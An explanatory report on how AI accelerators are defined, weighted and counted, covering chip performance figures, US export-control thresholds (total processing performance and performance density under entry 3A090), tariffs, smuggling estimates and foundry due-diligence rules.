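# Defining and Counting AI Accelerators: Device Scope, Performance Thresholds and A100-Equivalents

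## Background: what AI accelerators are and why they are counted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI systems. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game chips), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. In China, Huawei makes the Ascend series. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

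Governments now license, tax and try to trace AI chips, and forecasters add them up to estimate how fast AI can advance. Each of these tasks needs a rule for what counts as an AI chip and how much weight to give each one. The rules in use differ, partly because the hardware is hard to define and compare. A gaming card can also run a neural network, one component may contain several pieces of silicon, and a new chip can do the work of three or more old ones.

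### Why neural networks need matrix multiplication

A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights. To calculate each output of a layer, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, and applying them to the inputs is called matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and it needs one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Language models stack many such layers. Peake's survey of current designs, *AI Chip Architectures*, estimates that training a frontier model takes about 10<sup>25</sup> of these multiply-and-add steps.

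Most of the products do not depend on one another, so a machine can compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is poorly suited to this because it has a modest number of fast, flexible cores, which do well on long chains of varied instructions where each step needs the result of the last. An accelerator trades much of that flexibility for many simple units that multiply and add in parallel. Peake cites a comparison in which Google's first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU.

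AI accelerators differ from other processors in degree. A CPU can do the same mathematics slowly, and a GPU can also do other things. But data-centre GPUs have become much less suited to graphics. The A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, has no display connectors, and only a small part of its successor, the H100, can render images.

### Reading a chip's specifications

The headline figure for an accelerator is its peak number of arithmetic operations per second, usually in trillions. Makers write TFLOPS for floating-point numbers (those with a movable decimal point) and TOPS for whole numbers, and they count one multiply-and-add as two operations. The A100's rating follows directly from its design, as Nvidia (2020) described it. The chip has 108 processing blocks. Each block performs 1,024 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the clock, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second:

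108 × 1,024 × 1.41 billion × 2 ≈ 312 trillion operations per second.

This is a ceiling. A real program reaches it only if every unit has work on every tick, which never quite happens.

The rating applies to only one bit width, the number of bits that store each number in the calculation, and means little without it. The 312 trillion is the A100's rate for 16-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so halving the bit width roughly doubles the rate. The A100 can perform 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4. AI developers have found ways to work with less and less precise numbers, and Epoch AI describes a shift in common formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

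Makers also advertise a sparse rate, which is exactly twice the dense rate. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern called structured sparsity. The sparse rate assumes this shortcut, and the dense rate does not. To use it, a developer has to set half the weights to zero in the required pattern and then retrain the rest. Nvidia found in 2020 that networks treated this way lost almost no accuracy when run after training, but described using sparsity to speed up training as still a research problem. Export rules and most counts use dense rates. The two are easy to confuse because the H100's sparse 16-bit rate and dense 8-bit rate are both 1,979 trillion operations per second.

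The A100 and H100 are the usual yardsticks for other chips. In the table, the A100 figures come from Nvidia's own descriptions, and the H100's die area comes from Nvidia (2022). The H100's speeds are those of the shipped product, as listed in *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from Spheron, which rents out GPUs. Nvidia's 2022 announcement gave rounder, preliminary numbers (1,000 and 2,000 trillion operations per second, 3,000 GB/s) that still appear in comparisons.

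| | A100 (40 GB) | H100 (80 GB, SXM version) | H100 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year announced | 2020 | 2022 | |
| Dense rate at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Dense rate at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 624 | 1,979 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,555 | 3,350 | 2.2 |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 1.0 |

Memory bandwidth, the fourth row, is how fast the chip can fetch data from its memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. The 40 GB A100 has five stacks of eight dies each. Memory bandwidth has still grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. An H100 can perform about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

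How much memory speed limits a chip depends on the task. In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can fetch each weight once and use it many times. When a chatbot writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and each new token requires a pass over all the weights. With a single user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight it fetches, or one operation per byte, and the H100's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by processing many users' requests together. Still, two chips with equal arithmetic rates can differ widely in how fast they serve a model.

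Large models need many chips working together, so the links between chips also matter. Nvidia's NVLink carries 600 GB/s for an A100 and 900 GB/s for an H100, counting both directions. Connections between servers are usually much slower. A 200-gigabit InfiniBand port, a common choice when the A100 was current, carries 25 GB/s in each direction, compared with 300 GB/s for the A100's NVLink.

### From die to rack

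The word "chip" can refer to several physical things, so anyone counting chips has to choose one. Factories make processors on round silicon wafers, typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Factories then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. A package is the finished component, which contains one or more processor dies and, in most accelerators, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The A100 and H100 have one processor die per package, Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two, and its planned Rubin Ultra has four. Counting dies instead of packages therefore doubles the reported number of Blackwell chips.

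The package goes onto a circuit board, often called a card or module. One product name can cover several boards that perform differently. The H100 on Nvidia's SXM board has 132 active processing blocks, while the version on a standard PCIe card has 114 and runs slower. Several boards, commonly eight, go into a server with CPUs and networking equipment, and servers fill a rack. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs share one rack and one NVLink network, and buyers may treat the whole rack as a single machine.

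Cost estimates also depend on the level. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 component cost of accelerators from four designers at roughly $53 billion. This includes dies, packaging, memory and boards, but excludes host CPUs, network switches, cooling and buildings.

### Who counts chips, and for what

Export licensing is the oldest of the current purposes. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them to Nvidia's China-market H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's dense processing rate with the bit width of its operations. Licensing officers need a yes-or-no answer for a given product before it ships, so the test has to use figures available on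 a datasheet.

In January 2026, President Trump put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). The duty uses measures taken from export control and applies only to chips within two bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, which White & Case set out in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. National Law Review names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips affected. The H100 has enough arithmetic performance for the lower band, but its memory bandwidth is 3,350 GB/s and the band requires 4,500 GB/s. Chips for American data centres are exempt for now. A Commerce Department review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and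 does not currently touch* (2026).

Investigators count chips to detect missing ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is a quantity of mixed chips with the same performance as one H100). The range is wide because little is known about where exported chips end up. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country.

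The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. In November 2026 it was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 version, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. An inventory only works if the exporter and the auditor count the same thing, whether packages, boards or servers.

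Several researchers want to go further and limit computing power by international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) outside monitored facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder first step, a registry in which each state-of-the-art chip has a unique digital ID.

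Any such scheme would start from an incomplete list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals, notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Forecasters count chips because the total stock limits how much AI research, training and everyday use the world can support. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* is an open database of estimates made for this purpose. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and 72% of the computing power companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States. Forecasters can tolerate errors at the margin more easily than regulators can, because they can revise their numbers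 the next quarter. Chip makers also redesign products to fall just under legal limits, but have no reason to do so for a forecast.

### Three decisions behind every count

Anyone who counts chips has to decide which devices to include. Epoch AI includes a GPU or TPU in its hardware database if someone has used it to train a notable AI model or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, and it excludes CPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer GPUs as well, though they do not rule out that people could use these to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their draft relies instead on the total computing power of a cluster.

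Counting accelerators also requires a performance threshold. It can apply to a single chip, as in export control, or to a group of connected chips, as in the draft treaty. A low threshold covers ordinary computers, while a high one lets a buyer assemble many weaker chips that each fall below it. Some rules also set an upper limit. The American tariff applies only up to a TPP of 21,100, so the most powerful chips are exempt.

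The remaining choice is how much weight to give each device. Counting every chip as one is simplest, but it is misleading when the chips differ. Suppose one company owns 10,000 A100s and another owns 5,000 H100s. The first company has twice as many chips, but the second has 58% more capacity for dense 16-bit arithmetic (4.9 quintillion operations per second against 3.1 quintillion) and 8% more total memory bandwidth.

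Published estimates also differ depending on whether they count chips or computing power. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 147,645 A100s that Nvidia sold in early 2022, which amount to only 46,554 H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for about half of all AI chips sold but more than 66% of their computing power. Shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

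Weighting chips by arithmetic speed also requires choosing a bit width. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses each chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more. The choice between 8 and 16 bits doesn't change the H100's weight relative to the A100, since the H100 is 3.2 times as fast at either width. But a chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16 has half as much weight relative to an H100 when the two are compared at 8 bits.

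## Total processing performance and performance density

### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set the first US limits on AI chips that October, in a new control-list entry numbered 3A090. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and scored at least 4,800 when its operations per second (in trillions) were multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

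The transfer rate included all of a chip's inputs and outputs, in both directions, except traffic with volatile memory such as DRAM. The rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s, so a maker could not avoid it by slowing the links in software if the buyer could reverse the change. The arithmetic condition had separate branches for ordinary digital processors, for simpler digital units such as artificial neurons, and for analog circuits. An analog signal has no bit length, so the rule multiplied analog operations by 8. For a chip that mixed these types, the rule added the results together.

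The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Its 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits give 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the arithmetic limit, and its NVLink connections alone run at exactly 600 GB/s.

The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by failing either one. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that kept their arithmetic performance but had slower links, with NVLink at 400 GB/s. The totals below include the PCIe connection to the host computer, which also counts as input and output.

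| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense rate at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Rate × 16 bits (limit 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| PCIe (GB/s) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Total transfer rate (limit 600 GB/s) | 664 | 464 | 1,028 | 528 |
| Covered by the 2022 entry | Yes | No | Yes | No |

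The H800 therefore needed no licence under 3A090, even though its arithmetic performance was more than three times the limit. Nvidia also cut the chip's 64-bit performance to a small fraction of the H100's, but this mainly affects scientific simulation, since neural networks rarely use 64-bit numbers.

Slower links can delay training, because chips that train a model together continually exchange results and may have to wait for one another. Developers can avoid much of this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating, or by dividing the model so that less data has to move. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

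### Why BIS replaced the transfer limit

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 controls, and summarised and answered them in the preamble to the replacement rule, issued a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Several commenters said they could not work out how to do the calculation. One noted that the measure depended on the word "operations", which the rule left undefined and the industry uses inconsistently. BIS agreed that this was ambiguous. Another objected that the technical notes counted bit manipulation as an operation, which could cover almost any data processing, and asked how to classify parts for a router or network switch. BIS answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment.

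A field-programmable device has no fixed computing capacity until someone configures its circuits, so a commenter asked for a manual on rating such devices. BIS considered writing a guide with its technical advisory committee but decided to simplify the calculation instead. Another commenter saw a conflict between 3A090 and adjusted peak performance, an older control-list measure for computers. BIS replied that adjusted peak performance describes the combined performance of several chips, while 3A090 applies to individual chips.

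None of these complaints explains why BIS removed the transfer limit. The one comment about the limit in this part of the preamble asked only for a clearer definition, and BIS replied that it "retains this parameter". This conflicts with the rest of the rule, because the revised entry has no transfer limit. National Law Review also lists the removal of interconnect bandwidth among the rule's changes.

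BIS explains later in the preamble that it removed the transfer limit because it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips they covered. The description fits the A800 and H800. Without the transfer limit, total processing performance alone could bring a chip under control, and both products exceed the 4,800 threshold.

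Buyers could still get around the rule by buying more chips, each with lower processing performance. BIS added performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its silicon area, to stop them from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

### How to calculate TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the whole of 3A090, including the technical notes that define total processing performance (TPP). For each processing unit on the chip,

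TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

and the chip's TPP is the sum over all its units.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so the TOPS or TFLOPS figure on a datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The formula counts only multiply-accumulate steps, so it excludes bit manipulation.

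The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The 2022 wording used the longest of any input or output, which caused trouble for common AI hardware such as the A100, which can add up the products of 16-bit numbers in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Read literally, the 2022 wording gave that operation a bit length of 32, rather than the 16 it has under the new wording, and gave the A100 a score of 9,984. Yet the 2022 notes used a bit length of 16 in their own example, in which a chip performing 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second scored exactly 4,800.

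Many chips can work at several bit widths. If the TPP differs between bit widths, the highest one counts. Only dense rates count, so an exporter who used the H100's sparse 16-bit rate would get 31,664, twice the correct figure.

The instruction to add up all processing units is ambiguous. An A100 has tensor cores, which do matrix arithmetic, and general-purpose cores, which can perform another 78 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Including the general-purpose cores would raise its TPP by 1,248, but the figures in common use count only the tensor cores.

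An exporter can classify a chip entirely from the manufacturer's figures, without testing it, because the notes take the peak rate to be the highest that the manufacturer states in a manual or brochure. This depends on a truthful datasheet, which a foundry making a chip for an unfamiliar designer may not have. BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter half of the entry. An approved or authorised designer can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can rebut it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion), which it can estimate from the die area and the manufacturing process. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*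 (2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

### Performance density and the 3A090 limits

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die in the component made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface and are used at roughly the 16-nanometre generation and below. Memory dies such as DRAM do not count, nor do logic dies made on older, planar processes. A chip made entirely on a planar process would therefore have an applicable area of zero, and the notes give no method for calculating its density.

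The limits are:

- **3A090.a.1:** TPP of 4,800 or more.
- **3A090.a.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density of 5.92 or more.
- **3A090.b.1:** TPP of 2,400 or more and less than 4,800, and performance density of 1.6 or more and less than 5.92.
- **3A090.b.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density of 3.2 or more and less than 5.92.

Because the branches overlap, a chip can fit both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. In that case, the grid shows the stricter classification.

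| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Outside | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

In the 2023 preamble, BIS described 3A090.b as covering less powerful chips that a buyer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters can send many of these chips under a licence exception, after notifying BIS if the destination is China or another arms-embargoed country. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 is exempt from both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This exemption mostly affects gaming cards.

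These limits appear to have stayed the same through 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review some applications for China and Macau but did not amend the control list. In April, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline in a note to 3A090.a. In November, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and added five countries to those that need a licence. The November rule's summary mentions no change to the TPP or density limits, and Morrison Foerster lists none. The rule does use TPP in a new way, as a quantity that can be added up across a whole data centre.

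### Three chips worked through

**A100.** The chip performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second at 16 bits.

- At 16 bits: 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- At 8 bits: 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992
- At 4 bits: 2 × 624 × 4 = 4,992

All three widths give a TPP of 4,992, which exceeds 4,800, so the A100 falls under 3A090.a.1. Its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 mm² = 6.04, just above the 5.92 limit, so it also meets 3A090.a.2. The A800 has the same values and classification.

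**H100.** The datasheet rates already include the factor of 2.

- At 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- At 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Rounding in the published rates causes the small difference. The higher result gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, about 3.3 times the limit, and a density of 15,832 ÷ 814 mm² = 19.4. The H800 again has the same values.

**Blackwell Ultra**, the two-die GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems, has dense rates of about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits.

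- At 16 bits: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000
- At 8 bits: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- At 4 bits: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The 4-bit result is the highest, so the TPP is 60,000, or 30,000 per die. Chip-making equipment can print a die no larger than 858 mm², so the two dies cover at most 1,716 mm² and the performance density is at least about 35.

One Blackwell Ultra equals 3.8 H100s by TPP, but its peak rate for training at 16 or 8 bits is only 2.5 times the H100's.

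### What the density limits prevent

If a maker cut the A100's design into three equal parts and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and a die area of about 275 mm². A rule with only the 4,800 TPP limit would let a buyer import three of these chips without a licence and match the A100's TPP. But dividing the design reduces TPP and die area in the same proportion, so each chip keeps the A100's performance density of 6.04 and is still controlled under 3A090.a.2.

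Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, falls under 3A090.a because of its performance density, although its TPP is well under half of 4,800. Its dense 8-bit rate of about 242 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 1,936, and its die is only about 294 mm², which gives a density of 6.6.

The protection stops at a TPP of 1,600. If the maker cut the A100 into quarters, each part would have a TPP of 1,248 and would be outside the entry at any density. At the density of the newer H100, a chip with a TPP of 1,599 would need only about 82 mm² of silicon, and ten of them would match an H100's arithmetic performance. Below 1,600, the rule relies on the inconvenience of using many small chips. The buyer would have to supply each chip with memory and connect them all, which takes money and power and slows down training.

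A maker can also keep a chip outside 3A090 by using a large, slow die. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 has a density below 3.2 if its die is larger than about 750 mm², which factories can print. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, the density has to be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 mm², more than any single die can provide. A single-die data-centre chip outside 3A090 can therefore have a TPP of at most just under 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. A chip with two dies of the maximum size could reach about 2,745.

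Applicable die area includes the whole die, whether or not all of its circuits work, so a maker can take a large, fast die, disable most of its arithmetic units and get a low performance density. Nvidia's H20, a cut-down version of the H100, has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9.

A smaller reduction can move a chip from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. If Nvidia had cut the A100's speed by 4%, to a TPP of 4,799, its performance density would have been 5.81 and it would have met only the limits for 3A090.b.

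### When halving the bit width does not double the rate

TPP treats one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit or four 4-bit operations. On the A100, each halving of the bit width doubles the rate, so the choice among these formats doesn't change its TPP. Designers decide how much faster a chip runs at shorter widths, and some provide no extra speed. A multiplier for numbers half as long needs well under half the circuitry, so a designer could fit more than twice as many in the same space. But the chip must then deliver numbers to all of them and add up the results, often at higher precision.

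The table gives dense rates in trillions of operations per second. For AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU v4 they are the makers' published figures.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | – | 1,248 | 4,992 (any of the three) |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | – | – | 4,400 (16 bits) |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 (4 bits) |
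| MI355X | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 10,066 | 60,396 (6 bits) |

The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its TPP is 2,200 for 8-bit arithmetic and 4,400 for 16-bit. The higher value is the one that counts under the rule. Google gives the die area as less than 600 mm², so the performance density is above 7.3 and the chip falls under 3A090.a.2.

The MI355X reaches its highest TPP at an unusual width, 6 bits. It runs 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, and multiplying that rate by 6 gives a TPP of 60,396, 50% higher than at any other width in the table. Blackwell Ultra has nearly the same TPP and nearly the same rates at 16 and 8 bits, but it is about 50% faster at 4 bits and half as fast at 6 bits.

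This matters little for a yes-or-no limit of 4,800, because both chips are far above it at every bit width. It matters more when people use TPP to compare chips or add them up. Developers who do not use 4-bit or 6-bit numbers do not benefit from the top third of either chip's score. A maker could also lower a chip's TPP by removing its fastest short number format, without affecting 16-bit training.

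The bit length is sometimes open to dispute. TF32, a format common in AI training, takes up 32 bits in memory, but the multiplier uses only 19 of them. The technical notes do not specify which number to use. The choice does not affect the A100's TPP, because its TF32 rate of 156 trillion operations per second gives 4,992 at 32 bits and 2,964 at 19, and neither exceeds its TPP at other bit lengths. Amazon's first Trainium chip runs TF32 at 190 trillion operations per second, the same rate as for 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 3,610 if the bit length is 19 and 6,080 if it is 32, so it exceeds the 4,800 limit only if all 32 bits are counted.

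## Which devices count

To apply a limit on total processing performance (TPP), one must know which products it covers. US export controls classify products by processor type, the maker's intended market and the manufacturing process. Forecasters use simpler rules, and the results differ most for gaming cards, CPUs and AI chips of unusual design.

### Types of processor

Entry 3A090 covers any integrated circuit that has at least one digital processing unit and meets the thresholds for TPP and performance density. A note in the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025 gives examples: GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors (which calculate inside the memory array), vision and text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices and application-specific integrated circuits. The last term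 can describe any chip designed for one job, such as bitcoin mining or network switching.

The list is open-ended, so a type of chip missing from it is not exempt. CPUs are not listed, but a CPU is an integrated circuit with digital processing units, and one that reached the performance limits would fall under the entry. The note mainly prevents exporters from arguing that a chip with an unfamiliar name is outside the rule. The performance limits mainly determine which chips are covered. Without them, the entry would cover the neural processor in almost every new phone. Customs codes, which also classify goods by type, are too coarse to separate AI chips from other processors.

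Most accelerators cross borders inside boards and servers, so the control list also covers computers that contain 3A090 chips, under entry 4A090. But a server usually has encryption functions too, which can place it in a different entry with lighter restrictions. The 2022 rule addressed this with a catch-all for any other listed item that met the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the catch-all with new ".z" paragraphs in nine existing entries for electronic components, computers, and encryption hardware and software. A server with H100s and ordinary encryption therefore falls under a .z paragraph and keeps the restrictions that apply to its chips.

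Likewise, if a chip is exempt from 3A090 because it is a weaker consumer product, a computer that contains it is not covered by 4A090 or the .z paragraphs. As the note is worded, this applies to a server with eight exempt gaming cards as well as a home computer with one.

### The data-centre test

A chip is exempt from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The entry still covers consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but their exporters may be able to use a licence exception instead of applying for a licence. BIS created this exception, Notified Advanced Computing, in 2023. It requires advance notice of exports to China and other arms-embargoed countries so that officials can object. A companion exception covers other destinations and requires no notice.

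| Performance | Designed or marketed for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 3A090.a, no notified exception | 3A090.a, exception available |
| TPP of 1,600 to below 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | 3A090.a, no notified exception | Exempt |
| Within the limits of 3A090.b only | 3A090.b, exception available | Exempt |

The entry does not define "designed or marketed". Because of the "or", a chip designed for gamers still counts as a data-centre chip if its maker advertises it to cloud companies. Physical features are an unreliable guide. Nvidia's L40, for example, is a data-centre card but has four display connectors. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card driver forbids most data-centre use, which supports the case that the cards are consumer products. But the test depends on what the maker does, so a buyer who ignores the licence and fills a data centre with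 gaming cards does not change their classification.

The test can also restrict a less powerful card more tightly than a more powerful one. The L4, the small data-centre card with a TPP of 1,936, is in 3A090.a and does not qualify for the notified exception, while the RTX 4090, a gaming card with 2.7 times the TPP, does.

### Gaming cards at the limit

Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, was the fastest gaming card of its generation. Its published dense rate is about 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 661 × 8, or about 5,285. That put the card in 3A090.a when the 2023 limits took effect. Nvidia then released the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market, with 14,592 active cores instead of 16,384. The 11% reduction lowered its TPP to about 4,708.

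Nvidia used a different method for the next generation's RTX 5090D, which has the same 21,760 cores as the RTX 5090 but a 29% lower rate for AI arithmetic. Nvidia advertises a sparse rate of 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The dense rate is half that, or 1,187.5 trillion, and multiplying by the 4-bit length gives a TPP of 4,750, which is 1% below the limit.

| Card | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | As a gaming card | If sold for data centres |
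|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, exception available | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | Exempt | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, exception available | 3A090.a |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 | Exempt | 3A090.a |

All four cards have a performance density above 5.92, so the two reduced cards would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed them for data centres, even though their TPP is below 4,800. A chip maker can therefore give a consumer product about three times the TPP of a dense data-centre chip (4,799 against 1,599) before 3A090 applies.

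### The January 2025 foundry rule

A chip's designer knows its TPP and intended market best. Many designers have no factory and hire a foundry such as TSMC to make their chips, and the foundry is often the exporter. In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits of 3A090, and that foundries had no guidance for checking what customers told them about such chips.

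A foundry has several reasons not to rely on a customer's stated performance. Its contract may forbid it from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file. If a different company packages the chip, the customer can have that company combine several modest dies into a product that exceeds the limits. BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical" and described Chinese companies buying through intermediaries and shell companies. Huawei, for example, relied on TSMC for Ascend dies until the controls tightened, according to You and colleagues.

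The rule therefore relies on two facts that are easier to check: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which it can confirm with the company that packages the chip. If a logic chip comes from a process at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry and the packaging company must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. Without the presumption about data centres, a foundry could treat a chip with a TPP below 4,800 as an exempt consumer product. The presumption applies only to these two kinds of company, so Nvidia still classifies its own finished products by TPP and density.

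The foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption if a suitable party vouches for the chip. The table lists the conditions that applied before BIS narrowed some of them in November 2026.

| Who vouches | Conditions | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted and listed the company | TPP and density are outside 3A090.a |
| Authorised designer | Based in Taiwan or a listed partner country, with no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country; provides information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter | TPP and density are outside 3A090.a |
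| Foundry | Packages the chip itself, outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Transistor count is below the limit |
| Approved packaging company | BIS has vetted and listed the company | Transistor count is below the limit |

The limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The note gives no figure for 2028, so read literally, the limit returns to 30 billion that year, presumably because of a drafting error.

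The count covers every advanced logic die in the package, so splitting a design into smaller dies does not lower it. The quick way to estimate the count is to multiply each die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. For TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a common estimate is about 91 million, so a package with more than about 330 mm² of logic silicon would exceed 30 billion. This method tends to overestimate, giving about 75 billion for the A100, which has 54 billion. In close cases, the company can estimate the count from the design file instead.

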